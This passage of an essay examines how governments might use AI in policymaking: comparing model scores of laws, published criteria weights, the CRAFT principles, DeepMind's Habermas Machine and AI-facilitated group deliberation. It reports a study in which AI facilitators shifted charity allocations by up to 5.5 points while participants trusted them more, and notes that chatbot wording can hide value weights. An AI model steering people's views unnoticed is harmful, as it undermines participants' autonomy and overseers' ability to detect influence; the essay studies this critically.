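Officials can also check for value choices by putting the same question to several models. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) used the same prompt to have six commercial models score AI laws on how strongly they addressed goals such as competition and national security. On the AI provisions of an American defense bill, Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave national security about 71 out of 100, while a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek gave it about 39. An official can see from a gap that wide that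 the score depends on judgment. Agreement between models would be less informative, since they may share a bias.

### Publishing the weights

Carvão and colleagues also built their own scoring instrument, which makes its value choices public. It covers five goals, each with a list of criteria and their published weights. Under the safety and security goal, requirements to test AI systems count for 25 percent of the score and protection for whistleblowers counts for 10 percent. The software compares the meaning of passages in a law with the criteria. The researchers interviewed 24 experts, used 91 laws and other policy documents to develop the instrument, and then applied it to 883 more.

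The weights can decide which bill scores higher. Suppose one bill scores 80 on testing and 20 on whistleblowers, a second scores 40 and 90, and the two score the same on everything else. With the published weights, these two criteria give the first bill 22 points and the second 19. If testing counted for 15 percent and whistleblowers for 20 percent, the first would get 16 points and the second 24. Anyone who cares more about whistleblowers can see why the first bill won and recalculate the scores.

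However, the instrument measures how much a law discusses a subject, not whether it promotes or restricts it. A bill imposing export controls and a bill abolishing them could get similar scores. The instrument also did not separate its own categories clearly. The 20 documents that the researchers had chosen as models of safety and security policy scored slightly higher on national security, on average, than on safety. Carvão and colleagues found that the commercial models concentrated on a law's main subject and missed its secondary goals. But there is no correct score to show which approach was better, and they do not claim that theirs was.

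The experts interviewed found the weights too abstract to criticize as numbers, which is a problem for any plan to expose value choices by publishing the weights. Residents can easily argue about whether a rural death should count three times as much as another, but not about "25 percent for testing."

### Guidance for officials

A record of prompts shows who framed the question. For the canceled humanities grants, the prompt helped show that government officials had set the criterion and could not blame ChatGPT for it.

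*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models in policymaking* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, July 2026) comes close to requiring such a record. The letters stand for control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Officials should stay able to do the work without the model, check its output against original sources, name a person who answers for each decision, and look for groups and perspectives that the model under-represents. They should also say where and how they used the model, with more detail when it contributed to the substance than when it only improved the language. Fourie and colleagues followed this rule themselves, disclosing that a model had helped to gather and synthesize sources and had drafted their summary table.

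They offer principles but do not test whether following them improves policy. Their distinction between language and substance is also hard to apply to value choices. A model that changes "prevents more deaths overall" to "most effective" has edited only a phrase, but it has hidden the weight given to total deaths. None of the five principles explicitly asks officials to publish weights or rival options.

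*How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026), British advice published in November, focuses more on questions that officials never ask. Laura Gilbert, a former director of the Incubator for AI at 10 Downing Street, recalls watching four men from the same school write policy overnight with pizza and beer. She also describes a 2022 order that prison staff stop calling prisoners "residents". Government sources said that softer words had damaged public confidence, but she could find no poll that had asked the public about it. Research suggests that negative labels make other people expect a person to reoffend, although she found no study showing that the word "resident" reduces reoffending. She argues that a good process would have weighed this evidence, admitted its limits and "made a judgement in the open".

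An AI system could quickly find that research and point out that nobody had polled the public. But it could not settle the matter, because some people think the language of punishment should be harsh whatever its effect on reoffending. Useful advice would separate that belief from the claim about public confidence, which evidence can test.

### AI-assisted deliberation

Other researchers have used AI to help citizens themselves discuss value choices. The best-known system is the "Habermas Machine", which Google DeepMind researchers described in 2024 and named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who wrote about public discussion.

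In the experiments, up to five people each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second predicted how each person would rank them, and the system combined those rankings as in a ranked-choice election. Participants then ranked the leading statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, and the system used those criticisms to revise it. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

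*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of AI mediation with 5,734 UK residents. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 percent preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and that the groups ended up less divided than they began. The AI's first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their size, but its revised statements gave minority opinions extra weight.

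The rule for combining opinions is a value choice. Suppose five people rate two statements out of 10. Four of them give the first statement 9 and one gives it 1, for a total of 37. All five give the second statement 7, for a total of 35. A rule that adds up the ratings favors the first statement, while a rule that protects the least satisfied person favors the second. DeepMind researchers compared rules of both kinds in a system that preceded the Habermas Machine. The Habermas Machine uses rankings, partly because people can exaggerate ratings, but a ranking rule also affects how much a minority counts. Designers can at least publish the rule so that people can argue about it, which isn't possible with a weighting that is implicit in a chatbot's wording.

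The group statement may make disagreement harder to see, since the system searches for wording that everyone can endorse. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that aiming for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not make consensus its goal. It also cites Oleart and Palomo Hernández, who argue that faith in technological solutions reinforces depoliticization. vTaiwan, a platform Taiwan has used on subjects such as ride-sharing, comes closer to Pielke's honest broker. Sorota explains in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* that it analyzes thousands of public comments to show where people agree and where they still differ, without recommending a policy.

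Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments never spoke to one another. In *Opportunities and potential pitfalls of AI-supported democracy*, Sætra argues that such contact is essential because deliberation is valuable when citizens meet, puzzle over one another's preferences and become curious about them. He had defended the idea of AI policymaking in 2020, but here he wants AI to support deliberation rather than replace it.

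Researchers later tested AI in live discussions. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people in groups of three to divide money among charities. Each group held three five-minute text discussions, and the researchers distributed $7,200 according to the results. The first study compared AI facilitators from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the second compared two styles of AI facilitation with no facilitator.

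The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having one, mainly because they felt that it included everyone. Measures of who took part showed no improvement. The facilitators also changed the share that some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points, and participants reported greater trust in the process under the same conditions. These shifts were found in an exploratory analysis and need to be replicated, and a five-minute chat is a poor model of a citizens' assembly. Still, they are a good reason to measure steering directly, since participants' satisfaction would not have revealed it.

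*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) is more reassuring. Before a group discussion, some participants reflected with the help of an AI system, some used a static alternative, and others were in a control group. Opinions moved in the same overall direction and by almost the same amount in all three conditions (0.73, 0.76 and 0.79). Opinions within groups converged most when members had prepared with the AI. That is desirable if they understood one another better, but the numbers alone don't establish this.

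Researchers need a standard for judging how AI changes opinions. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares how people's opinions change after talking to a chatbot with how opinions changed in earlier deliberative polls on the same policy proposals. This is a sensible benchmark, although someone who thinks a poll's briefing materials were slanted will not accept it.

AI facilitation may also keep people away. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study in which people, especially those skeptical of AI, were less willing to join a deliberation that AI would facilitate. The people in Parisi and colleagues' study liked AI facilitation, but they had already agreed to take part in an experiment. A public assembly that used AI could lose the citizens most likely to question its use.

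### Objections

Every list of options leaves something out. Pielke compares honest brokers to travel websites, which tell people what they could do, not what they should do. But a website also has to decide which flights to show first. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with the Habermas Machine, which avoided exact duplicates among its candidate statements but did nothing else to ensure variety. Carvão and colleagues scored laws on five of the ten goals they had identified, leaving out labor and copyright. The best remedy is to let people add to the list. If residents could submit their own plan for the hospital and have it assessed on the same terms, the official's list would no longer limit the discussion.

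Officials may also ignore what the advice reveals. In 2014 Britain's Ministry of Justice gave 21 private companies responsibility for supervising lower-risk offenders and paid them by results. Data on reoffending took two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute it to a particular company. By Gilbert's own account, probation staff objected and a parliamentary committee warned in 2016 that the payment model could not work, though she blames such failures on questions that nobody asked. Ending the contracts early cost £467 million. A warning from an AI system would be even easier to ignore, because the system cannot resign in protest or testify to a committee. Caputo admits that Congress may prefer not to look closely at agencies, so that it can blame them for unpopular results.

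A department could require the official to explain in her own words which losses she accepts and why, and to publish the explanation with the decision. She might still copy it from a chatbot, but opponents could hold her to it. None of the experiments described here observed officials making real policy decisions with this kind of advice, so its effect on their decisions remains unknown.

The most serious objection applies even if officials read every word. Sorota writes that "a decision explained is still a decision imposed". Ofqual's openness about its aims did not help students who learned of their own losses only on results day. An explanation can even make people less likely to object if it makes an unfair process look fair. Participants trusted AI facilitators that were steering them, which suggests that this could happen.

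Hospital residents would therefore need the page of options while they could still change the outcome, and somebody with the power to reconsider the decision. Caputo's right to sue would help if the page misrepresented an option, but not if residents accepted every figure and disagreed only with the weight given to rural deaths, because courts usually leave lawful choices of that kind to the government. Those residents would have to take their case to the commission, parliament or the voters.
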